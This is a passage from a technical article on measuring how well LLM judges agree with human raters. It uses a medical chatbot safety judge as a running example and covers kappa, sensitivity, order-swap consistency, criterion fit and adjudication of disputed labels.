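Which judge is better depends on the use, although Collot and colleagues prefer A. A safety team that must not miss violations would choose A, while a team with few reviewers might prefer B. Even for comparing models, A's advantage is smaller than its balanced accuracy suggests, because its false alarms add random variation to the reported rates and make a true difference harder to see. Dividing Youden's index by the spread of the verdicts, √(y(1 − y)), gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so the two would need almost the same number of graded items to detect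 a small difference.

Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that best ranked five models in 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' sensitivity and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, which made about half of them worse than guessing. Real candidates are rarely that bad, so the size of the advantage may differ in practice.

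Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which error a judge makes more often, because a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 84% have the same average as the reverse. The company should therefore publish the four counts, sensitivity and specificity, and the score of the always-PASS baseline. The counts also show how many replies each rate is based on, and a sensitivity measured on 100 dangerous replies is much less certain than one measured on 1,000. The company can add kappa for comparison with other studies if it also gives the share of FAILs.

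Stable rates are still an assumption. If the improved chatbot no longer makes obvious mistakes, the remaining dangerous replies may be harder for the judge to recognize, which would lower its sensitivity. Collot and colleagues point out that a judge may also make different errors on different models, for example by favoring output from its own model family. In that case, the rates have to be measured separately for each model.

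### Scores on a scale

If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, plain agreement and ordinary kappa treat a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences as worse:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is either the difference between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). With quadratic weights, a difference of four points carries sixteen times the penalty of a difference of one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weights for an ordered score and compares the resulting kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five annotators.

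Weighted kappa is also unreliable when ratings are lopsided. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal reasoning and gave almost everything a 4 or a 5, which made kappa misleadingly low. On one quality, both annotators gave every item a 5, so statistics that rely on variation were undefined. On another measure, whose values were well spread out, linear weighted kappa was 0.91.

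#### Correlation and offset

Rank correlation asks whether the judge puts the items in the same order as people do. Kendall's tau compares every pair of items. If C pairs are in the same order for both and D are in the opposite order, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Spearman's rho is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither changes if the judge adds a point to every score. A mean offset detects exactly that:

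mean offset = average of (judge's score − human score)

Suppose clinicians give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The statistics disagree completely about how good the judge is:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 |
| Mean offset | +1.0 |

This judge works perfectly if the company only wants to find the weakest replies, but if every reply needs a score of 4 to pass, it wrongly passes the one that clinicians scored 3.

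Scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low, so a mean offset of zero doesn't show that the judge's scores are right. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also reports the mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of the differences, and the share of replies where the judge and human scores are within one point of each other. It also warns against calculating agreement within a narrow band of scores. Among replies that all deserve about a 4, small scoring errors determine the ranking, so correlation is low even for a good judge.

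The intraclass correlation measures agreement in both order and level with a single number, which is 0.77 for the four replies above. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) uses it to compare the average scores of twelve graduate students and six models on 150 items. Both groups scored the items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Their agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied by task.

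#### Ties

People who score on a short scale often give two items the same score, and rank correlations handle ties badly. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, had people rate answers from 1 to 3, and on average 56% of the pairs within a task were tied. In one task every answer received a 1, so there was no human ranking to compare with the judge's.

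An older study with GPT-4 as the judge used pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge orders as people do, counting correctly predicted ties as right. For measures with finer scores, a threshold sets how small a difference must be to count as a tie. GPT-4 scored 0.81 with a reference answer in its prompt and 0.62 without one.

The choice among standard statistics may matter less than their variety suggests. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found broadly similar patterns with Pearson correlation, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, but none of them helped much to explain why judges and people disagreed.

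### Choices between two answers

When the judge picks the better of two answers, the usual score is the share of pairs on which it picks the one people preferred. Many judges are swayed by which answer comes first, so the developer should ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The strict version of the score is

accuracy with order swapped = pairs on which the judge picks the human choice both times / all pairs

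Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, right in only one order on 20, and wrong in both on 10. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 80%, but its strict accuracy is 70%. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% on average and 0% on the strict measure, while one that guesses at random in each order gets 50% and 25%. Strict accuracy has a lower baseline, so readers need to know which measure a report uses.

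LLM judges often give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped, though the rate varies a lot between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small older model. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges were inconsistent 31% of the time on average, and the best one 24%. *LLMAdBench* counted a verdict as consistent if the judge switched its choice between A and B after the swap, or if a tie stayed a tie.

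*Ideation Arena* (2026) repeated 500 comparisons of research proposals with 11 judges, swapping the order of the proposals. Ten judges gave consistent verdicts on overall quality in 71% to 93% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 45%. The ranking of judges by accuracy was still almost the same in both orders (ρ = 0.94). Testing in one order may therefore be enough to choose between judges, even when it isn't enough to trust their individual verdicts.

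If the judge will run in both orders in daily use, the developer has to combine its two answers into one verdict. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) turns them into a win for one model or a tie before measuring agreement. If the human annotators had to pick a winner, a tie from the judge then counts as a miss. If they could also choose a tie, the developer can score all three labels, but should check that high agreement doesn't come from the judge calling everything a tie.

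Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for pairs because the two labels are naturally balanced. Randomizing the order balances the labels A and B, but people may still prefer one system's answers much more often. If people prefer the new chatbot's answer in 85% of pairs, a judge that always recognizes and picks that chatbot's answer has an accuracy of 85%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to check for this problem by calculating the judge's agreement separately for pairs in which people preferred a given system and pairs in which they preferred its opponent.

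### Matching the statistic to the verdict

One study may need several statistics. Across three datasets, Han and Kim used Kendall's tau for average expert scores, Spearman's rho for average annotator scores, and macro-F1 for majority pass-or-fail decisions. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each format.

| Verdict format | Main figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Four counts, sensitivity, specificity, always-PASS baseline | Two rates may rank judges differently |
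| Several unordered labels | Share correct within each human label, kappa | Rare labels give unstable rates |
| Short ordered scale | Weighted kappa, mean offset, share within one point | Kappa is hard to read if most scores are the same |
| Fine numerical score | Rank correlation, mean offset, mean absolute error | Correlation ignores a constant shift |
| Choice between two answers | Accuracy in both orders, share of consistent verdicts | Consistent verdicts can still be wrong |

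A score used as a pass-or-fail verdict belongs in the first row, with the cut-off already applied, because rank correlation can be excellent even when the cut-off is in the wrong place.

### Good agreement, wrong scores

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on an easy task to see how well they do when people hardly disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and 13 judges decided whether each answer matched the reference answers. Eleven judges were language models, all now old, and two were simple programs that looked for matching text. Three people labeled a sample of 1,200 answers and agreed with their majority label 98.5% of the time.

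The study measures agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa except for the chance term. Pi's chance term is based on the two raters' pooled labels and assumes that both raters draw from the same distribution. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because kappa treats a difference in how often the raters use each label as part of chance, and a validation should detect such differences. The two statistics are usually close. Both are 0.43 for the company's judge. When FAIL drops to 5% and the judge fails 18.3% of the replies, kappa is 0.19 and pi is 0.16.

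The best judges, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached a pi of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people. Percent agreement separated the judges poorly. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its pi was only about 0.6. Some judges with more than 90% agreement gave a model a total score that differed from the human score by more than 10 points.

Thakur and colleagues' table of scores shows larger gaps than the 5 points they give as the maximum error of the best judges. People marked 56.5% of one model's answers as correct, while Llama-3 70B marked 64.0%, a gap of 7.5 points. GPT-4 Turbo, with a pi of 0.87, was within 4.25 points of the human scores for all nine models. Two judges with nearly the same agreement with people can therefore produce noticeably different scores.

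#### Ranking systems with a weaker judge

Some judges with poor agreement still ranked the nine models well:

| Judge | Scott's pi | Rank correlation with the human ranking | Error in total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.98 | 4 points too low to 3 too high |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1 to 8 points too high |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 5 to 18 points too high |
| Program that looks for a reference answer in the text | 0.64 | 0.99 | 10 to 22 points too low |

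The text-matching program rejected many correct answers because they used different wording, but it did this to every model, so the models' ranking barely changed. The models were also fairly easy to rank because their human scores ranged from 56% to 91.5%. A judge with errors of this size might not distinguish two versions of the same chatbot whose scores differ by two points.

The statistic should reflect what the judge is for. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), which labels search results as relevant or not, measures agreement on individual labels with Krippendorff's alpha and agreement on the ranking of search systems with Kendall's tau. If the company only wants to know which of several very different chatbots is safest, agreement on the ranking may be enough. But if it wants to stop dangerous replies before patients see them, the judge has to be right about each reply, which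 agreement on the ranking doesn't measure.

### The present range in healthcare

More recent figures come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies published up to February 2026. They compared the results of those that reported one of three common statistics:

| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
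| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with expert scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the judges by their agreement scores. GPT-5.2 had the lowest agreement, 0.66, but it chose among four labels for how closely two medical terms matched. The highest, 0.96, came from four models that together scored multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines. Agreement also depends on how a study compares the judge with its experts. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

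The review also mentions a study with agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one label being much more common than the others. That may be so, but balanced labels can produce nearly the same gap. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.50, so agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of 0.60.

The company's 77.6% agreement is within the review's range, a little below the median, but its kappa of 0.43 is below the review's range for kappa. The judge looks worse on kappa, but the company can't learn from either comparison that its judge misses 40 of every 100 dangerous replies.

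## Why a judge that follows its instructions still disagrees with people

The company's judge gives the literal label in 95% of its verdicts but matches the clinicians in only 77.6%. Most of that gap comes from the rule in its prompt. Criterion fit measures how well the rule stands in for the clinicians' judgment:

criterion fit = items on which the literal label equals the human label (R = H) / all items

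The rule as worded gives the clinicians' answer on 304 of the 380 replies with a valid verdict, so criterion fit is 80%. This calculation doesn't use the judge's verdicts, so a developer can measure criterion fit before choosing a model, and changing the model doesn't alter it. A judge that applied the rule perfectly would agree with the clinicians on only those 304 replies.

### Sorting the 85 disagreements

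The judge and the clinicians disagree on 85 replies. Comparing both with the literal label shows where each disagreement arose:

| | The rule gives the clinicians' answer (R = H) | The rule gives the other answer (R ≠ H) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge applied the rule (J = R) | 290 replies: judge and clinicians agree | 71 replies: they disagree |
| Judge misapplied the rule (J ≠ R) | 14 replies: they disagree | 5 replies: they agree |

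In 71 of the 85 disagreements, the judge applied the rule correctly, but the rule gave a different answer from the clinicians'. The replies about ibuprofen and cetirizine are examples, one in each direction. In the other 14, the judge misapplied a rule that would have given the clinicians' answer. On five other replies, the judge matched the clinicians because it broke the rule.

A model that followed the rule perfectly would fix the 14 errors but lose the five lucky matches, so agreement would rise by only nine replies, from 295 to 304. A better rule could recover up to 71 replies. The company should therefore work on the rule before it pays for a stronger model.

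With more than two labels, a judge can disagree with a human both because it misapplied the rubric and because the rubric was wrong for that item. This happens, for example, when the rubric calls for a 3, the judge gives a 4 and the human label is a 2.

The 14 misapplied cases can also come from how a criterion is worded. Han and Kim describe a criterion that a medical reply met only if it did not ask the user for more information. They tested it on an invented reply that contained only follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed because it asked such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. A criterion without the negation might have prevented this reversal.

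The company knows that the rule and the clinicians differ on the 71 replies, but not why. The rule may test for the wrong thing or leave out something the clinicians take for granted.

### A prompt that asks the wrong question

The mismatch between the company's rule and the clinicians' question is easy to see, but such a mismatch is harder to notice when the question in the prompt sounds like the right one.

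*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports a mismatch of this kind in Rodrigues's earlier work. In that work, three AI agents (a planner, a booking agent and an advisor) planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge received six true facts about the trip and one agent's message, and listed the facts that the message contradicted. When the agents could read each other's full messages, the average share of contradicted facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues first took this as a sign that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates.

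But agents that read each other's messages also discuss them. A planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. This sentence mentions the wrong city only to point out the conflict. The prompt told the judge to count any incompatible statement, so the judge followed its instructions when it counted sentences like this one.

Rodrigues then had three models from different companies label the facts in 1,832 saved messages, using a new prompt that separated wrong values an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to someone else. When both kinds counted as errors, as in the original prompt, their labels reproduced most of the increase (0.1996). When only the agents' own claims counted, the difference was −0.0208 (95% confidence interval −0.0458 to 0.0041). By majority vote, the models labeled 49 of the 50 messages in which the planner or advisor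 had seen the booking agent's error as attributing the wrong city to another source, and none as asserting it.

A more capable judge that followed the original instruction would have flagged the same sentences. Changing the question removed the apparent effect, and the new prompt needs no more model calls than the old one.

The study shows that the two questions have different answers, but we don't yet know which answer people would give, because all the labels come from language models. Rodrigues is still waiting for human labels on 120 of the messages. It is also unclear whether sharing messages spreads a few errors. In new runs from November 2026, the agents' own wrong claims fell by 0.0505 when two judges had to agree on each one, but rose by 0.0161 when either judge's label was enough. Mentions of wrong values rose under both counts.

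To check for this problem, the company can ask the clinicians to write down why they passed or failed each reply where they disagree with the rule. If they often cite something the prompt never mentions, such as a missing drug interaction, the judge is applying different criteria from theirs.

### Conventions the prompt leaves out

A prompt can include the right question and still omit something the human raters knew. Sometimes this happens because researchers give people and judges different instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes how this happened with SummEval, a widely used set of news summaries with human scores. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies asked LLM judges to score one summary at a time or to choose between two. Some studies used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some gave a different definition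 of fluency or none. Comparing the annotators' instructions with the judge's prompt is enough to find such differences.

Matching human labels is harder when the annotators followed a convention that nobody wrote down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked for unwritten conventions in nine sets of items, called panels, from seven public datasets. The panels contain 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. Three of the judges were LLMs, and a fourth, Jev, is a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On all seven panels that used ordered levels for most criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The same was true when a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, replaced Jev.

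#### The ELLIPSE essays

Jev fell furthest short of the human raters on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Rao and Callison-Burch used 258 essays, and for the human label they averaged the two scores and rounded the result to a whole level.

| Judge | Exact match with the label | Average difference from the label |
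|---|---|---|
| Jev | 13.4% | 1.25 levels too low |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% | 1.28 levels too low |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% | 1.16 levels too low |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% | 0.77 levels too low |
| Decider | 47.1% | 0.46 levels too low |

The two raters gave the same score 51.4% of the time. When Jev's score differed from the label, it was too low 99.5% of the time. Yet Jev ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Adding one level to every score would have raised the exact-match rates of Jev and the three LLM judges to between 46.8% and 59.6%. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift after seeing the labels, so it describes the errors and is not a tested correction. It suggests that these judges could tell better essays from worse ones but scored them more harshly than the raters did.

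The wording of the grammar levels may explain why. An essay belongs at level 1 if it has errors "throughout", at level 2 if it has "many" and at level 3 if it has "some", but the descriptions don't give error counts to separate these levels. Trained raters know from reading many learners' essays how many errors count as "many" for a learner, while the judges had only the descriptions. On one essay, both raters gave grammar a 2 and every judge in the comparison gave it a 1. Gemini's explanation was that nearly every clause contained an error, which fits the description of level 1.

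The scores for cohesion, or how well an essay's ideas connect, support this explanation. The level descriptions for cohesion include features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. Jev and the LLM judges matched 36% to 45% of the cohesion labels, close to the 45% rate at which the raters matched each other. On grammar, Jev and the LLM judges matched 0.4% to 19% of the labels, while the raters matched each other 50% of the time.

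The rubric's wording on grammar may be too vague for a literal reading to give just one label. If so, telling the judge to follow the rubric more closely wouldn't help, but adding example essays for each level might.

#### Other explanations for the low scores

Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory. They worked out the likely conventions from the judges' errors and did not test whether adding them to the prompt would help. Several other things could have lowered the scores:

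- **The researchers' own wording.** Their prompt described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have led the judges to compare learners with native writers.
- **Habits shared by the models.** The judges may be reluctant to award high levels, or may have learned from similar training data to penalize small errors.
- **Rounding.** Almost half of the labels fell midway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. This accounts for about 0.23 of a level.

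Random mistakes by the raters don't explain the disagreement well, because they would have put the judges' scores above the label about as often as below it.

The Decider's results are harder to explain by missing conventions. It read the same descriptions, without example essays, and when it scored the essays in a second answer format, it matched 51.0% of the labels, close to the raters' 51.4%. The published list of its training sources doesn't name ELLIPSE. At least one model could therefore score much as the raters did without being told their conventions, and Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for this. They suggest repeating the test with example essays for each level and without the phrase about native-like writing.

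#### The same criterion in two collections

In another comparison, two collections of chatbot conversations, PersonaChat and Topical-Chat, had an identically worded question about how interesting a response was, with a three-level scale. Jev and the LLM judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human labels on PersonaChat, but at most 0.31 levels below on Topical-Chat. The human raters gave the top level in 59.4% of their PersonaChat ratings and 34.7% of their Topical-Chat ratings.

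Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people judge how interesting a response is relative to others in the same collection. The collections differ in more than their raters' standards, because Topical-Chat responses also draw on supplied facts and the top level of the rating scale mentions "an interesting fact". But the company should still allow for the same effect. Clinicians who have just read fifty poor replies may accept a mediocre one that they would otherwise fail, and a judge that sees one reply at a time can't make the same adjustment.

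Raters' conventions can also be stricter than the written criteria. One criterion in Topical-Chat asked only whether a response was understandable, even if it was badly formed in other ways. Two of three raters failed a response in which the speaker said they didn't watch a show "but" didn't really watch it. All the judges passed it, since the meaning was clear. The two raters seem to have treated self-contradiction as a failure, although the criterion in the judges' prompt doesn't mention it.

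### The same words, read differently

Giving the judge and the annotators identical instructions removes one source of disagreement, but they may still understand the words differently. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) studies ways to make a language model write about a chosen topic. An LLM judge scored the texts 0, 1 or 2 on several qualities. To check the judge, the researchers scored 1,200 texts themselves, using the same instructions and without knowing which method had produced each text.

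The linear weighted kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.779 for whether the text covered the chosen topic, 0.620 for fluency, and only 0.456 for whether the text followed its prompt. Much of the disagreement about following the prompt came from 176 texts that the researchers scored 1 and the judge scored 2. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the text explained what the word "belief" means. The judge rated the connection to the prompt as strong, while the researchers rated it as weak, perhaps because they expected an explanation of a particular belief.

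If we count those 176 texts as matches, exact agreement on this quality rises from 69% to 84%, about the same as for the other two. A single difference in reading therefore explains most of the shortfall.

It isn't clear that the judge was wrong. The human raters were the study's authors, who knew what they wanted to measure. They agreed well with one another, with an average kappa of 0.82 across all the qualities on 30 shared texts, but people outside the project might have sided with the judge. Readers who had no part in writing the prompt could test this by labeling the texts according to its literal wording. If those readers disagreed with one another, the prompt would need a sentence or an example to settle such cases.

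People can also read a criterion more generously than the judge does. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine learning experts checked research plans against lists of required features. They tended to accept a feature even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. The majority verdict of three leading models, working from the same guidelines, had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. Leniency may explain only part of this disagreement, but the guidelines could remove that part by stating whether an imperfect attempt counts.

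### A notion of quality that judges share

LLM judges can also agree with each other about quality in a way that people don't. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this using scores from three people and five LLM judges on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of individual scorers, so neither group gains an advantage from having its scores averaged.

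| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Language quality | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, language quality and made-up content, LLM judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% as high as agreement among people on language quality, and 66% as high on made-up content. This gap was much smaller on task quality, which covers requirements that a reader can verify.

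A short calculation shows that the judges must share something that people don't. Suppose judges and people all responded to one common notion of quality, and their remaining errors were independent. The correlation between two judges would then be

(judge–person correlation)² / person–person correlation

Judges agree with each other far more than a notion of quality shared with people would produce. For language quality, that shared notion would produce a correlation between judges of 0.207² / 0.357 = 0.12, but the actual correlation was 0.356. For made-up content, it would produce 0.16, compared with an actual 0.349. Even for task quality, it would produce 0.37, compared with 0.530.

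Averaging more judges reduces the effect of their individual errors, but not of the errors they share. On task quality, the average of two judges matched the human reference slightly better than a single person did. For the subjective rubrics, Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolated from five judges to an unlimited number and found that the average would still fall slightly short of one person. The judges' correlation would be about 0.40 for language quality, compared with 0.43 for a person, and 0.43 for made-up content, compared with 0.44.

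Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in individual errors. They compared Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers on the ordered scales with the three LLM judges' answers on the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent, even allowing for each judge's general tendency to score too low or too high. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them, even if the judges work differently.

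Neither study can establish what the judges share. They may have learned similar ideas of good writing from similar training data. Or they may agree because they all apply the rubric as worded, while people rely on unwritten conventions. Mukherjee and colleagues add that noisy labels, ambiguous items and material the models already knew could also contribute. Their evidence that the gap closes when answers are verifiable comes from one rubric, although the result held in all three subject areas they tested.

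Careful readers without the raters' training could label the same items by applying the rubric literally, which would help separate the first two explanations. If their labels matched the judges', the rubric would be missing something the raters knew. If their labels matched the raters' instead, the judges would be using a standard of their own, and the problem would be low criterion adherence.

### Whether clearer wording helps

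Clearer wording helps judges interpret a clause the same way, but people may interpret it differently. When Han and Kim had an editor model rewrite the clauses their judges disagreed on, the judges agreed more with each other but not detectably more with people. For comparison, the editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random. These edits barely changed agreement among the judges on the news summaries. On all three datasets, though, agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones.

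The differences were small and none was statistically clear, so the study does not show that targeted editing does harm. It may still not help, because the editor saw the judges' verdicts and explanations but no human labels, so it couldn't know which reading of an ambiguous clause the annotators had used. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small number of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should say.

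Other work has found more benefit from changing rubrics. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues on essay scoring and instruction following, in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to raise agreement between judges and people, while more complex rubrics lowered it. They also cite *ResearchRubrics* (2025), in which concrete examples raised agreement but criteria expanded by a language model lowered it.

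These results are compatible if what helps a judge is information about how people decide. An example labeled by clinicians shows the judge where their cutoff is. Han and Kim's editor also added examples to about half of the clauses it targeted, but it took them from items on which all five judges had agreed, so they could only show a judge how other judges decide.

Mukherjee and colleagues found some direct evidence that human-rated examples help when they trained judges on health questions in three Indian languages. Ordinary fine-tuning made the judges use more of the scale, but moved their scores on some rubrics further from people's. Only the two methods that put human-rated examples in the prompt improved the correlation with people on all four rubrics. The researchers tried these methods on just one model, and the better correlation was still only 0.184, so examples alone didn't make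 it a good judge.

#### Rewriting the company's rule

The company could replace its rule with "FAIL if the reply omits a warning that could prevent serious harm" and add several replies that the clinicians have labeled, along with the reasons for their labels. One could be about an unsafe combination of medicines, and another a harmless reply that doesn't need to mention a doctor.

This would probably improve criterion fit, but criterion adherence may fall, because the new rule is harder to apply. Spotting a missing warning takes medical knowledge. The literal labels also cost more, because the company now needs readers with enough training to apply the rule. Breaking the rule into specific checks, such as whether the reply warns about interactions with medicines the patient has mentioned, would make it easier to apply.

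The examples and reasons should come from the development set, not from the 71 test replies.

### Standards that change during grading

A rule can also fail to match the judgments of the people it is meant to represent because they have changed their minds. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests grading criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and then looks for automatic checks that match those grades.

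The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria refined them later, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, so the participants could not have written a complete list in advance. The study had only nine participants working on a supplied task, so it can't show how common this is.

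If the clinicians' standards drift as they label, no fixed rule can match both their first fifty labels and their last fifty. The company can reduce this drift by having the clinicians grade a practice batch and agree on a definition before they start on the test replies. At the end, the clinicians can relabel a random sample of the early replies without seeing their original labels. If most of the changes go in one direction, the standard has moved. The later standard may well be better, because the clinicians have seen more kinds of failure by then, but they need to apply it to the early replies too.

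### When the human label is wrong

The 71 disagreements count as failures of the rule only if the clinicians' labels are right. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of a human label that is hard to defend. A chatbot claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply, and two of three raters called its answer entirely accurate. Jev and the LLM judges rated it only partially accurate, and the LLM judges identified the false claim. The criterion reserved the top level for entirely correct answers, so the judges had applied it properly.

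This answer would be among the 71 cases in the company's table where J = R and R ≠ H. Sorting by literal label doesn't show whether the rule is bad or the human label is wrong, so someone has to look at the item again.

Reference answers can be wrong as well. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, generated grading rubrics for spreadsheet tasks and revised them after comparing solutions from three models. AI reviewers then examined 19 of the revisions and concluded that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 of those tasks. They also judged that four of the revisions had made the rubric worse, including some that accepted a mistake all three models had made. When several models disagree with a label, that is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong.

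#### How to adjudicate

The company can send the disputed replies to clinicians who haven't seen them. These clinicians label each reply and write down their reason without seeing the first label, the rule or the judge's verdict. They also shouldn't see the judge's explanation, because a fluent but wrong argument may persuade them. They can look up any medical fact they are unsure about in a reliable reference work.

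The results separate three situations:

- **The new clinicians uphold the first label.** The disagreement is real. If their reason is something the rule doesn't mention, the company has found a gap in the rule.
- **They reverse it, and the first clinicians agree that they made a slip.** The human label was wrong, and the company corrects it.
- **They are divided, or the first clinicians stand by their decision.** The reply is contested. Rewriting the rule to match one side would only hide the difference of opinion.

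The company should mix the 85 disputed replies with a random sample of the 295 on which the judge and the clinicians agreed. If it reviews only the disputed replies, every correction turns a mismatch into a match, so agreement can only rise. Replies that the judge and the clinicians both misjudged would still count as correct verdicts, and the random sample shows how common these are. The new clinicians shouldn't know which replies were disputed, or they may look harder for errors in those.

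Correcting any label changes H, so the company has to recalculate criterion fit and sort the disagreements again. It should publish the agreement figures for the original and corrected labels side by side, and state how many labels it changed in each direction.

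## Combining the measurements into one accuracy figure

The company has four figures for its judge: a valid-verdict rate of 95%, criterion adherence of 95%, criterion fit of 80% and task alignment of 77.6%. Someone deciding whether to use the judge will probably want one number. The obvious choice is overall accuracy, the share of all 400 replies on which the judge returns the clinicians' answer. The valid-verdict rate and task alignment determine it exactly. Criterion adherence and criterion fit help explain it but only narrow down its possible values.

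### Valid-verdict rate times task alignment

If an output without a verdict counts as wrong, then

overall accuracy = valid-verdict rate × task alignment

This holds because the number of valid verdicts cancels out:

380/400 × 295/380 = 295/400 = 73.75%

The formula works for any number of labels, whatever the cause of the judge's mistakes, but both rates must come from the same items. Multiplying a valid-verdict rate from last month's traffic by task alignment from a test set gives only an estimate.

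Laddha and colleagues calculate accuracy among readable verdicts by dividing accuracy over all outputs by their "Instruction Following Rate".

Missing verdicts are easy to count twice. If the company had already counted its 20 unusable outputs as mismatches, its agreement figure would be 73.75%, and multiplying that by 0.95 would wrongly lower it to 70.1%. The same mistake can happen when a developer has filled in missing verdicts with a default label, because the agreement figure then already covers every item. Kappa can't replace task alignment in the formula because it isn't a share of items.

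The product can also hide where the missing verdicts fall. Suppose the clinicians failed 10 of the 20 replies on which the judge returned no verdict. The full set would then contain 110 dangerous replies, and the judge would have caught 60 of them, or 54.5%. Its sensitivity among valid verdicts alone is 60%. Overall accuracy would be 73.75% however the clinicians rated those 20 replies, so the company should also calculate sensitivity over all 400 replies.

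### How adherence and fit determine task alignment

Write F for criterion adherence, S for criterion fit and A for task alignment. Let p be the share of valid verdicts on which all three decisions agree (J = R and R = H). The 380 replies with a valid verdict fall into four cells:

| | R = H | R ≠ H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| J = R | p: 290 replies | F − p: 71 replies | F: 361 replies |
| J ≠ R | S − p: 14 replies | 1 − F − S + p: 5 replies | 1 − F: 19 replies |
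| Total | S: 304 replies | 1 − S: 76 replies | 380 replies |

The judge matches the clinicians on the 290 replies where all three decisions agree. It also matches them on the five where the judge broke the rule and the rule was wrong. With only PASS and FAIL available, a verdict that differs from R must equal H if R also differs from H. Adding these two cells gives

A = p + (1 − F − S + p) = 1 − F − S + 2p

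For the company, this is 1 − 0.95 − 0.80 + 2 × 290/380 = 0.776, or 295 replies.

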